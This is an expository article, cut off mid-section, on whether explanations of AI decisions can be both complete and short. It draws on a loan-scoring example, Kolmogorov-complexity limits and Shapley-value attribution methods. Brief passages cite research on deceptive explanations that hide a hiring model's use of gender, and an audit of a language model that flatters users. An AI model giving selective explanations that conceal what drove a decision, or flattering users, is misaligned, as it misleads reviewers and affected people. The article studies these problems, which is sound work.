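# Can an AI explain the role of every input in a large decision without overwhelming the person who reviews it?

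## What would it take to account for every input?

Explainable AI is a field of computer science that studies how to explain why an AI system produced a given output. It is needed because nobody writes down the rules that a modern credit model or language model follows. Instead, training adjusts a very large collection of numbers until the outputs fit past examples, and reading those numbers afterwards explains very little. Yet banks and public offices act on the outputs, and often a person has to approve them first or answer for them later.

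An input is any single item a decision may depend on, such as a field in a form, a passage in a text or a sensor reading. A decision is the system's output for one case. The reviewer, sometimes called the operator, is the person who must approve, correct or reject that decision. Researchers call an explanation local when it covers one decision, and global when it covers how the system decides in every case. The two are easy to confuse, but they can differ. A bank can have good evidence that income matters most across all its customers, even if it denied one customer a loan because of something else.

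### A loan application with 301 inputs

Suppose a bank scores each loan application from 301 inputs. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) describes the usual procedure. The lender records a set of variables when the applicant applies, a model uses them to estimate the probability that the applicant will default, and the lender declines the application if that probability exceeds a threshold it chose beforehand.

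The model in *Fair Models in Credit* (2023) used many ordinary inputs, including the average number of transactions per day, the highest and lowest balance, the number of payments to grocery shops or hospitals, the applicant's rent, and the size of the loan relative to income. A loan officer could understand any one of these, but there are too many to take in at once, and the researchers grouped the inputs into categories before asking which ones mattered.

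An account with one plain 20-word sentence about each input would come to 6,020 words. One such sentence might be "The applicant's average balance over the past twelve months was £410, and this raised the predicted risk of default slightly." In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and put the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, the account would take about 25 minutes to read.

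That much reading is tolerable for a single important decision. But a reviewer with twenty applications a day would spend more than eight hours reading and have no time left to decide anything. Checking the explanations would take even longer. If she spends one minute per input comparing the sentence with the applicant's documents, a single application takes five hours.

Language models can have far more inputs. They process text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and some models accept a million tokens in one prompt, or roughly 750,000 words. A person would need about 53 hours to read that prompt once, and reading an explanation of which passages the answer depended on would take additional time.

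A 500-word page takes two minutes to read but has room for only 25 sentences of 20 words, one per input. That leaves out the other 276 inputs, and a person or an algorithm has to choose which ones.

### Forms an explanation can take

One can read the main forms of explanation as different ways of making that choice. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) sorts explanations into fourteen types by format, while Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 papers on measuring the quality of explanations, make do with five broader ones. A reviewer is most likely to meet these:

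- An attribution gives each input a number that states how much it contributed to one decision. The best-known kind, the Shapley value, averages the change that comes from adding an input to every possible group of the others.
- A sufficient set is a group of inputs whose actual values fix the decision whatever the other inputs are. It can take the form of a rule, such as "decline anyone with two defaults in the past year".
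- A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision.
- A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes as its working before it answers.
- A model simple enough to read, such as a short scoring sheet, serves as its own explanation.

An attribution assigns a value to each of the 301 inputs, and someone then decides to show only the top ten. A counterfactual explanation includes only some of the inputs from the start. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They reasoned that a model may contain millions of interlinked variables, which are extremely hard to convey to a layperson, and that an explanation of how the decision depends on external facts can leave them out. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that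 the lender would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000.

A readable model has fewer parts, so its explanation doesn't need to be cut, but only if its designers kept it small. A weighted sum of 301 inputs is transparent in every term, yet it still takes the reviewer 25 minutes to check. Engineers also build readable copies of unreadable models. A reviewer who is shown a copy learns how the copy works, so somebody has to test whether it behaves like the original.

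### What the explanation is for

The inputs a reader needs depend on what she plans to do with the explanation. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, gives the example of a single system with several audiences. A developer may want to check the quality of the data, a domain expert may compare the prediction with her knowledge of the field, and a person affected by the outcome may ask why it occurred or what could change it.

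*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats finding errors in a model as a decision problem. A developer has to choose a repaired version of the model without knowing the correct answers for a set of new cases, and succeeds to the extent that the repaired version gets those cases right. An explanation is useful if it improves that choice, even if it is partial or unintelligible to anyone outside the team. The paper treats auditing as a separate problem. In its example, a researcher wants to know what caused a language model to flatter its users, perhaps a systematic error in the training data. The researcher is trying to learn about the system, so an explanation of one answer may help little.

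In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) call a decision contestable when the person concerned has enough information to demand that the institution revoke it. They separate this from recourse, which is guidance on getting a better result next time, and from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all. For justification, the burden of proof is on developers and authorities, who have to show that the model is reliable, whereas a person who contests a decision has to find the error herself.

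Huang and Grote disagree with Wachter and colleagues, who hoped that counterfactuals would help people understand a decision, contest it and obtain a different one in future. Counterfactuals have become the usual method for recourse, but Huang and Grote consider them an inefficient way to detect mistakes in the data or the computation.

When responsibility has to be assigned, later readers such as auditors need a record that will withstand scrutiny. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formality and accountability some readers require can conflict with the simplicity that end users want. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) points out that explanations in public administration let people judge both a single decision and whether the institution should have deployed the system at all. People who cannot contest their own case may still join others in contesting the whole system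 if the explanation reveals an unfair policy behind it.

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, describe the differences in terms of two kinds of mistake, false positives and false negatives. A loan applicant who plans to act on a list of reasons needs one without false positives, because changing a listed item ought to change the decision. She also wants the list to be short. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions will accept a long list and can use her own knowledge to weed out false positives, but a false negative, something relevant that the list leaves out, may cause her to miss a discovery.

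The bank's reviewer is looking for anything wrong, so an omission can make her search fail, as it can the scientist's. But she has only about as much time as the applicant.

### Coverage, faithfulness and brevity

What she needs from an explanation comes down to three properties, for which the literature has a confusing number of names.

Coverage is how much of the basis for a decision the explanation mentions. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022) lists it under the name "completeness", and *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* describes it as "the whole truth". Dembinsky and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the share of cases for which a method yields any explanation at all.

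Faithfulness, or "nothing but the truth", is how closely the explanation matches what the system actually does. Brevity is also called compactness or parsimony. Subhash and colleagues define it by the mental effort a reader needs, though they concede that the formulas in use measure size, such as the number of inputs or rules. One formula they report finds the fewest inputs someone could keep while the model's output stays within a chosen tolerance. This makes the trade-off between faithfulness and brevity explicit, since a looser tolerance allows a shorter list.

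An explanation can easily meet one or two of these requirements and still fail the reader. "The bank considered all 301 inputs" is short, true, and in a sense complete, but nobody could use it to check a decision. Grouping the inputs is a more serious attempt, but the result depends on how each group is summarized. *Fair Models in Credit* added up the attributions within each category, which ranked larger categories higher because they naturally collect larger totals. It therefore also took averages, and by that measure the categories for the loan and the applicant's finances weighed more. A reviewer who saw only one of the two charts could get a different idea of what the model relies on, and she couldn't spot an individual wrong entry in either.

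An account of a decision can be true and still omit the input that mattered. Suppose the bank measures risk in points and declines anything above 100. A typical applicant scores 60. This applicant's income is £30,000 rather than the typical £45,000, which adds 16 points. Her loan is large relative to her income, which adds 14. A missed payment on her record, which actually belongs to another customer with the same name, adds 20. The remaining 298 inputs add 2 between them. The total is 112, so the bank declines.

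The bank sends her a counterfactual explanation saying that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. This is correct, since the higher income would have lowered her score from 112 to 96. It also follows good practice. Dembinsky and colleagues note that a helpful counterfactual should propose only feasible changes, and nobody can go back and make a payment on time. So the applicant checks her income, finds the figure right, and tries to earn more. If the bank had corrected its record, her score would have been 92 and she would have got the loan on her present salary. The explanation gave her usable guidance for next time but no grounds for contesting the refusal, and a reviewer who read only that explanation would have approved the refusal.

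Two tests that Subhash and colleagues collect from earlier work show what went wrong. The score of the actual application is *f*(*x*), and *E* is the set of inputs in the explanation, here just income.

The first test sets the inputs in *E* to typical values and measures how far the score moves, |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *E*)|. A large change means the listed inputs mattered, so the test guards against false positives. Setting income to a typical value moves the score by 16 points, enough to reverse the decision.

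The second test keeps only the inputs in *E*, sets everything else to typical values, and measures |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with only *E*)|. A large gap means that the list omits something important. With only the low income kept, the score is 76, which is 36 points from the real score and well under the threshold, so low income alone would not have led to a refusal. Both results depend on which values count as typical, and the survey stresses that this choice significantly affects such tests.

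Dembinsky and colleagues combine correctness and completeness into a single criterion, fidelity, arguing that an explanation missing a key input misrepresents the model anyway and that the two are hard to measure separately. This may be sensible for ranking explanation methods, but it seems a loss for a reviewer. She can check a statement against the file but has nothing to check when an input is omitted, so false statements and omissions call for different precautions.

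The omission in the loan example was innocent, but an omission can also be deliberate. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) consider a hiring model in which gender influences decisions. For one strong candidate, qualifications and social skills are enough by themselves to produce the offer. An explanation that lists only those lets a reader derive the correct decision but hides the model's use of gender. Decision fidelity is their term for how well an explanation lets a reader derive the correct decision. They distinguish it from explanation fidelity, which is how well the explanation agrees with a trusted reference account of the same decision. They also prove that a hidden input can be detected if two cases differ only in that input and receive different decisions. A reviewer may never see such a pair, because with 301 inputs, two applications that agree on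 300 of them will be rare unless someone constructs one on purpose.

Subhash and colleagues observe that faithfulness and simplicity go together if the model itself is small enough to read. Otherwise, the more faithful an explanation becomes, the closer it gets to being a copy of the model, just as long and difficult. They mention a proposal to judge explanation methods across the full range of trade-offs between faithfulness and simplicity instead of at a single point. A bank could then at least see how much faithfulness it loses by insisting on a one-page explanation. Better methods can reduce that loss, but only up to a point, since there are proofs that the two demands conflict for some models.

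## Can an explanation be both short and complete?

Proving that some explanations have to be long requires a measure of length that doesn't depend on who writes them. One such measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a given object and then stops. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a string of 10,000 ones, which has very low complexity because a one-line program prints it. The digits of π look random, but a short program produces them too. For a record of 10,000 coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself.

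The choice of programming language hardly matters, because a compiler of fixed length can translate programs from one language into another. Switching languages therefore changes the complexity of any object by at most a constant. However, no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every object. A short description proves that an object is simple, but a person who hasn't found one generally can't tell whether one exists.

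The complexity of a decision-making model is the length of the shortest program that lists its answer to every possible application. An explanation that lets a reader work out every answer exactly can't be shorter than that, apart from a constant. This is a demanding standard of completeness, and even a short text that met it might baffle the reader. For example, a program that computes π can be short, but nobody can see the thousandth digit by looking at it.

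### Too few short explanations

Suppose a model answers yes or no from three yes/no inputs. The inputs can combine in eight ways, so a table of eight bits records everything the model does. There are 2⁸ = 256 different tables. With *n* inputs, there are 2ⁿ combinations and 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible tables.

An explanation is also a string of bits, and there are fewer than 2ᵐ strings shorter than *m* bits, so there are too few short explanations for every model to have its own. Fewer than one model in a million has a complete explanation more than 20 bits shorter than its table, whatever language the explanation uses.

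Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, suggest a way to turn bits into reading time. They take Brysbaert's 238 words a minute and assume 4.6 characters per word. At 7 bits per character, that comes to about 7,660 bits a minute. For nearly all functions of yes/no inputs, a complete description would take about this long to read:

| Yes/no inputs | Bits in the full table | Reading time, without breaks |
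|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 8 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 97 days |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 273 years |

At 7 bits per character, a 500-word page holds about 16,100 bits, which is enough for the table of a model with 13 inputs but not one with 14. For a model with 301 inputs, the number of bits needed has 91 digits. A real page holds less than this estimate, because ordinary English carries much less than 7 bits of information per character.

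### Why trained models may do better

The count includes every possible function, and most of them are useless because they approve one applicant and decline another who is almost identical, for no reason. A rule such as "decline anyone with two defaults in the past year" takes one line even if the application has 301 inputs. A weighted sum of all 301 needs one weight per input. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 4,816 bits, less than a third of a page, although bare numbers are hard to read.

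There is also evidence that neural networks tend to end up with simple functions. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied networks with seven yes/no inputs. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions. The researchers set the networks' parameters at random 100 million times and recorded the resulting function each time. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones. Even in a network they had adjusted to weaken this tendency, they estimated that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one.

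They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the other half. The networks did much better than chance when the function they had to learn was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

A model that predicts well after seeing only a small fraction of the possible cases has probably found a pattern much shorter than a full table of cases and answers. But the pattern may still be too long to fit on a page. For example, the weights of a large language model are vastly shorter than a table of its answers to every possible prompt, yet they take up billions of bits.

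### The complexity gap theorem

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) derives limits that apply to individual models, whether random or not. It treats the model as a function *f* and the explanation as a function *g* that imitates it, with Kolmogorov complexities *K*(*f*) and *K*(*g*). People can understand *g* only if *K*(*g*) is below some threshold. According to the complexity gap theorem, if *K*(*g*) is smaller than *K*(*f*) by more than a constant, then *f* and *g* give different outputs for at least one input.

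The proof is by contradiction. If *g* gave the same output as *f* in every case, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*. *K*(*f*) would then be no larger than *K*(*g*), which contradicts the assumption that *g* is simpler.

This is correct, but it comes close to restating the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, and it guarantees very little. The one disagreement could be in any of the more than 10⁹⁰ cases that 301 yes/no inputs allow. For example, the bank's model could follow a simple points rule but also contain a huge list of arbitrary exceptions for applicants who can't exist, such as 19-year-olds with forty years of mortgage payments. The list would make *K*(*f*) enormous, but an explanation that left it out would be short and give the right answer for everyone who will ever apply.

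Rao also derives a minimum size for the worst error, but that minimum is just the smallest possible difference between two outputs. If the bank calculates scores to a hundredth of a point, the minimum is a hundredth of a point, however complex the model is.

Rao states a stronger result for random yes/no functions, where any explanation much simpler than the function is almost certain to be wrong in at least a quarter of cases. The theorem as stated is too broad, because it covers explanations nearly as long as the full table, and one that copies 60% of the table and answers "no" to everything else is wrong in only about 20% of cases. Rao's proof works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. With 20 inputs, an explanation of that length takes around 25 minutes to read, so any one-page summary of a random function would be badly wrong, although trained models are far from random.

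### More inputs and narrower explanations

For numerical inputs such as income, Rao considers smooth models, whose output can't jump when an input changes slightly. One way to describe such a model is to divide each input's range into steps and record one score for each cell of the resulting grid. With ten steps per input, two inputs give 100 cells, six give a million, and *d* inputs give 10ᵈ.

The number of cells into which an explanation must divide the range of possible inputs depends on how much error the reader will tolerate. For a fixed number of inputs *d*, the description takes on the order of (*L*/δ)ᵈ log(*L*/δ) bits, where *L* is the fastest rate at which the output can change and δ is the tolerated error. In a model with six inputs, halving the tolerated error multiplies the number of cells by 64.

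A description of this length is always enough, but it isn't always necessary. For example, a weighted sum is smooth, and 301 weights describe it completely. Rao proposes a matching lower bound for every smooth function, but a model that gives everyone the same score is a counterexample, because one line describes it exactly.

Some smooth models do need very long descriptions. Putting either a small bump or a small dent in each of the grid's 10ᵈ cells gives 2 to the power 10ᵈ different models, so the counting argument applies again. A bank would have to study its model to find out whether it is more like these or more like a weighted sum.

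The data may make this easier, because many of a bank's inputs move together, as an applicant's highest, lowest and average balances do. Real applications therefore occupy only a small part of the grid. Rao shows that the exponent then depends on the number of dimensions the data occupy. In Rao's example, data with 1,000 inputs lie close to a surface of 10 dimensions. That makes the grid far smaller, but with ten steps in each of 10 dimensions it still has ten billion cells. The result also concerns average error over the cases the model normally receives, which may not include an application that contains another customer's missed payment.

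A reviewer usually considers one application at a time, so a local explanation, which has to match the model only on similar applications, may be enough. Rao shows that, for any given length, the best local explanation is at least as accurate as the best global one. This follows because an explanation that is accurate everywhere is also accurate nearby.

Rao goes further and claims that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of *Lr*/δ, where *r* is the radius of the neighbourhood it covers. The proof works if the neighbourhood is so small that the output hardly changes within it, because a single number is then enough, as in "applications almost identical to this one score about 112". For larger neighbourhoods, the proof divides the space into small regions and has a program look up the score for each, but it doesn't count the bits needed to store those scores. Rao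 has therefore proved only that a local explanation can be short where the output hardly changes, which leaves open whether it can also be informative.

Rao concludes from these results that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error all at once. The argument requires the error to become substantial as models grow more complex, but it relies on the minimum error from the gap theorem, which doesn't grow with complexity. It therefore proves that a framework can't combine the first two goals with zero error, but not that it can't combine them with negligible error.

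Rao's more modest advice to regulators is sounder. Taken literally, a rule that requires "full explainability" without specifying a tolerable error requires zero error, so the explanation of a complex model would have to be as long as the model's shortest program. Rao recommends that regulators set both a maximum complexity and a maximum error, and check that some explanation can satisfy both.

### Four conditions that cannot all hold

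In May 2026, Suzuki and Wang published a related theorem that also covers systems whose answers involve chance, as language models' answers usually do. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold at once: the task is complex, the AI performs well, people can interpret the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful.

They call an explanation "completely faithful" if a fixed program could read it and calculate the probability of every possible answer to any desired precision. Interpretability is hard to define mathematically, so they use shortness in its place, since nobody can interpret an explanation that is too long to read.

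Let *x* be everything the AI receives in one case, such as a whole prompt, and let *y* be the correct answer. The theorem is an inequality:

−log *Q*(*y* | *x*) + ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ *C*(*y* | *x*) + *c*

- *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the AI gives to the correct answer, so −log *Q*(*y* | *x*) is low when the AI performs well. It is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 10 bits for a probability of one in a thousand.
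- ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits. The extra 2 log(ℓ + 1) is a small allowance for marking where the explanation ends.
- *C*(*y* | *x*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *y* when given *x*. This measures how complex the task is.
- *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI, the case or the answer.

Averaging both sides over all the cases the AI meets gives the version for a whole task.

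This holds because a complete explanation can serve as part of a program. Anyone who has the explanation knows the probability the AI assigns to each answer, and can give likely answers short codes and unlikely ones long codes. The code for *y* then takes about −log *Q*(*y* | *x*) bits. The explanation, the code and a fixed decoder together form a program that prints *y* given *x*, so their total length is at least *C*(*y* | *x*), the length of the shortest such program.

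Suppose the correct answer is a text with a complexity of 10,000 bits, and the AI predicts it well enough that its code takes only 1,000 bits. Leaving aside the constant and the small allowance, the explanation has to supply the other 9,000 bits, or about 280 words.

For many language models, a complete explanation already exists. Suzuki and Wang point out that anyone can download the code and weights of an open model, which completely determine its behaviour. But 7 billion weights of 8 bits each come to 56 billion bits, and a person reading day and night, at about 4 billion bits a year, would need 14 years to finish. Suzuki and Wang consider a model of this size extremely small by 2026 standards. Memorizing the weights would be even less feasible, since the record for reciting π is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

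This comparison shows that the weights are unreadable, but the proof doesn't use it. Someone might still be able to write a much shorter explanation that is just as complete, because the weights only set an upper limit on the length of the shortest complete explanation.

### What the inequality rules out

A program can always print an answer by quoting it, so *C*(*y* | *x*) is at most the length of the answer plus a constant. For a yes/no decision, it is at most a constant, and the inequality rules out nothing. The explanation "The model declines this application with certainty" doesn't mention any of the 301 inputs, yet it is short and, in Suzuki and Wang's sense, completely faithful, since it gives the probability of both possible answers.

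The inequality can matter when the output is long. An AI that writes a 10,000-word report might need an explanation of up to roughly 10,000 words, which takes 42 minutes to read. Even then, whether the explanation must be long depends on why the answers are complex. If they are complex because of chance, like coin tosses, an AI that gives every answer its true probability will have a high −log *Q*(*y* | *x*), which can satisfy the inequality however short the explanation is. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that if they measured complexity by entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability, their result would imply nothing about the length of explanations.

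Their version of the theorem has implications when the correct answers are hard to describe and the AI still predicts them well. They construct an artificial task with a single fixed answer that no short program can print. For real tasks, they concede there is little hope of calculating how complex the correct answers are. They instead hypothesize that no short program can generate good text, as suggested by the failure of programs to do so before large language models. This is plausible for language, but it is an empirical conjecture, and the theorem has no practical implications unless the conjecture is true.

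Suzuki and Wang extend the result to global explanations, which must be at least as long as any local one, up to a constant. The lower limit for a local explanation never exceeds the length of the answer, so the limit they get for a global explanation is far below 56 billion bits. Treating thousands of questions as one long input and their answers as one long output could give a stronger limit, but they don't do this.

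The definition of faithfulness matters more to a reviewer than any of these numbers. It requires an explanation to reproduce what the AI does, which is different from stating what each input contributed. A credit model's weights reproduce all of its decisions, but nobody who read them would learn that another customer's missed payment added 20 points to this applicant's score.

### Explaining only part of a system

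Suzuki and Wang conclude that in most applications people should give up complete faithfulness, because they can't simplify the task and won't accept poor performance or an unreadable explanation. Researchers should aim to explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and public institutions should design AI governance on the assumption that explanations are always incomplete. In the rare cases where a simpler model performs well enough, people can use it instead and explain it completely.

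The advice is sensible, but the theorem supports only part of it. The theorem applies only to completely faithful explanations, so it doesn't cover an explanation with even a tiny error. Suzuki and Wang leave limits on partly faithful explanations to future work. Nobody has proved whether the important parts of a complex decision fit on a page.

One of their propositions suggests that accepting a small loss of accuracy can sometimes make a complete explanation much shorter. They start with a simple task and shift a tiny amount of probability towards an answer that takes a very long program to describe. A complete description of the altered task has to identify that answer, so it can be arbitrarily long. Yet an AI that ignores the change has a short, complete explanation and performs almost as well as any AI could.

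There are also measurements on real networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examined 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It used explanations of how each network works internally to prove that the network achieves at least a certain accuracy. Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. Proofs that made less use of an understanding of the network tended to be longer, so a good explanation can evidently reduce the trade-off between length and strength of guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes judging explanations by whether they allow a better combination of short proof and strong guarantee than was available before. In these experiments, though, a "short" proof is one that a computer can check in few operations, and the guarantee concerns accuracy over many cases. A reviewer needs an explanation of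 one case that is short enough to read.

For the declined loan, such an account fits on one line: the points for income, loan size and the missed payment, and one total for everything else. The theorems of Rao and of Suzuki and Wang don't rule it out, because it describes one decision and isn't meant to predict the model's answers in other cases. But it is this simple only because the points add up. In many models the effect of one input depends on the values of others, so someone has to decide how to divide the total among them, and there are impossibility results for that step too.

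## How is a decision divided among its inputs?

In the declined application, low income added 16 points whether or not there was a missed payment on the record. In many models, though, the points one input adds depend on the other inputs. A model might treat low income and a missed payment as two signs of the same money trouble, and add fewer points for the pair than the sum of what each would add alone. It is then unclear how many of the pair's points are due to income.

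Game theorists studied this problem long before AI researchers did. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. The company wants to pay each employee for what she contributes, but her contribution depends on who else is there. Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in the early 1950s, now called the Shapley value. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967), he described this value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

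### The Shapley value

If all 301 inputs start at typical values and switch to the applicant's actual values one at a time, each switch may change the score. An input's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

Suppose low income alone adds 26 points to the typical score of 60, the missed payment alone adds 30, and the two together add 36. The large loan adds 14 and everything else adds 2, whatever the other inputs are. The applicant's score is again 112. If income switches before the missed payment, income adds 26 points and the missed payment adds the remaining 10. In the opposite order, the missed payment adds 30 and income adds only 6. Both orders are equally common, so income gets (26 + 6)/2 = 16 points and the missed payment gets (10 + 30)/2 = 20.

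The general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group *S* that doesn't contain input *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's score when only the inputs in *S* have their actual values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With three inputs, it is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group containing one other input, and 1/3 for the group containing both.

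Shapley derived the formula from a few properties, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Efficiency means that the inputs' values add up to the whole effect and that an input that never matters gets zero. Symmetry means that interchangeable inputs get equal values. Linearity means that if one model is the sum of two others, each input's value in that model is the sum of its values in the other two.

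The loan example shows why only one division satisfies these properties. Its score includes 26 points for low income, 30 for the missed payment, and a correction of −20 that applies only when both are present. By linearity, we can divide each part separately. Income gets all 26 points, since no other input affects them, and the missed payment gets all 30. The correction depends on both inputs in the same way, so each gets −10. The totals are again 16 for income and 20 for the missed payment. Any model's score can be broken up like this, and an effect that needs *k* inputs together is always split into *k* equal shares.

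In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the method now known as SHAP on Shapley values. They used a somewhat different list of properties, including consistency, which requires that an input's value not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before to every group of inputs. They thought symmetry followed from consistency and could be left out.

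Van Batenburg's bachelor's thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), shows that the properties on Lundberg and Lee's list don't guarantee equal shares for identical inputs. In the counterexample, each of two inputs adds 1 alone, and together they add 3. A rule that always removes the inputs in the same order has all the listed properties, but it gives 2 to one input and 1 to the other. Dividing joint effects equally is therefore a separate assumption about fairness, rather than something the model itself does.

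### What one number per input leaves out

An interaction is an effect that inputs have together and that cannot be split into separate effects. Consider three models that each take two yes/no inputs, A and B, and a case where both inputs are 1. The baseline, which supplies the value of an absent input, is 0 for both.

| Model | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B | Output after removing A |
|---|---|---|---|
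| 1 only if A and B are both 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Average of A and B | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 1 if either A or B is 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The attributions are identical, but removing A eliminates the result in one model, halves it in another, and makes no difference in the last. Choosing different numbers wouldn't fix this. In the model that needs both inputs, the result falls by 1 whether we remove A, B, or both, so no two numbers can match the loss from removing each input alone and also add up to the loss from removing both.

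The same thing can happen with the loan. Income gets 16 points and the missed payment 20, whether the effects add up or overlap. When they add up, correcting the bank's record lowers the score to 92, and the bank approves the loan. When they overlap, the correction lowers the score only to 102, because low income then counts for its full 26 points, and the bank still declines. A reviewer who sees only the attributions can't tell which model she is dealing with, so she can't tell whether the error decided the outcome.

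Interactions between inputs can also keep an important input off a short list. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's risk by 4 units, but only together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. The Shapley values are 2 for each of the interacting inputs, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice that gives two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting input would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either listed input. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

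One remedy is to report interactions as well. For two inputs, the interaction is *v*({A, B}) − *v*({A}) − *v*({B}) + *v*(∅), which is 1, 0 and −1 for the three models in the table. With more inputs, the interaction between two of them depends on which others are present, so it has to be averaged too.

A decision with 301 inputs has 45,150 pairs of inputs that could interact. An account with one 20-word sentence per pair would take about 63 hours to read and still leave out the 4,499,950 groups of three. Some methods for language models report only the largest interactions, which makes the account readable if there are few large ones.

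### How software estimates the values

Applying the formula directly requires scoring every possible group of inputs. For 301 inputs there are 2³⁰¹ groups, or about 4 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that scored a billion groups a second would need around 10⁷⁴ years.

A simple way around this is to average over a sample of the orders. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that this works for small or nearly additive models, but that regression gave much more accurate estimates for two decision trees with strong interactions.

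KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, is the best-known regression method. It selects groups of inputs at random and runs the model with only the inputs in each group present. It then looks for one number per input such that adding up the numbers for a group comes as close as possible to the change in score. An error on a group of *k* inputs counts with this weight:

(*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*) ]

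C(*n*, *k*) is the number of groups of size *k*. With 301 inputs, a group of one has a weight of 1/301, while any particular group of 150 has a weight near zero. Lundberg and Lee showed that a regression with these weights gives exactly the Shapley values if it includes every group. The model doesn't have to be additive.

When the software samples only some of the groups, however, interactions that the regression can't represent cause errors in the estimates. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for interactions to the regression and estimates Shapley values more accurately. A popular trick is to sample each group together with the group of all the remaining inputs. The paper also shows that this works because it is equivalent to including a term for every pair of inputs.

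KernelSHAP can be used on any model because it needs only the outputs, but methods designed for one type of model are much faster. A decision tree, for example, leads each applicant through a series of questions to an endpoint with a score. If there are six questions on the way to an endpoint, at most six inputs affect whether an applicant reaches it, so at most 2⁶ = 64 groups of inputs matter there. By linearity, the software can work out each endpoint separately and add up the results, even for a model made of hundreds of trees. The answer is exact for a given set of baseline cases, but the software needs access to the trees. A common variant replaces the baseline cases with an approximation, estimating the effect of an absent input from how many training cases took each branch.

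Another option is to train a second model, an approximator, to predict the attributions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) trained approximators to minimize KernelSHAP's regression error over many cases. Once trained, an approximator produces all the attributions for a new case in a single step, fast enough for systems that must respond within milliseconds. With a baseline of zero, it agreed with a slow, careful KernelSHAP calculation about the most important input around 90% of the time.

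This approach assumes that new cases resemble the training cases. A file that contains another customer's missed payment may be unusual in a way that makes the approximation poor, and nothing would alert the reviewer.

### What it means for an input to be absent

All these methods need a score for an application with some inputs missing, but most models can't run with blanks. Substitute values have to fill them, and the choice of values changes the attributions even when the calculation is exact.

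A fixed baseline compares each input with one reference value. The declined applicant earns £30,000, which adds 16 points compared with a typical income of £45,000. If the points change evenly with income, the same £30,000 adds only about 2 points compared with £32,000, and subtracts about 2 points, in her favour, compared with £28,000.

Zero is a common baseline, but it can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that uses height, weight and gender. If the data code men as 0, being male gets an attribution of 0. If the data code men as 1 and the model is adjusted to give the same predictions, being male gets −10 for the same person.

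Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference for a refused loan should be an applicant close to the approval threshold, because the notice is meant to explain why the bank declined the loan instead of approving it. They examine a procedure from *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo. The procedure allows such a reference, but the paper's illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every input. An applicant compared with that profile may learn how she differs from an excellent customer rather than what kept her from being approved.

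Many methods average over a range of possible values for the absent inputs instead of using a single reference. A marginal baseline draws these values from other applicants' records regardless of the inputs that are present, while a conditional baseline draws them only from records compatible with those inputs.

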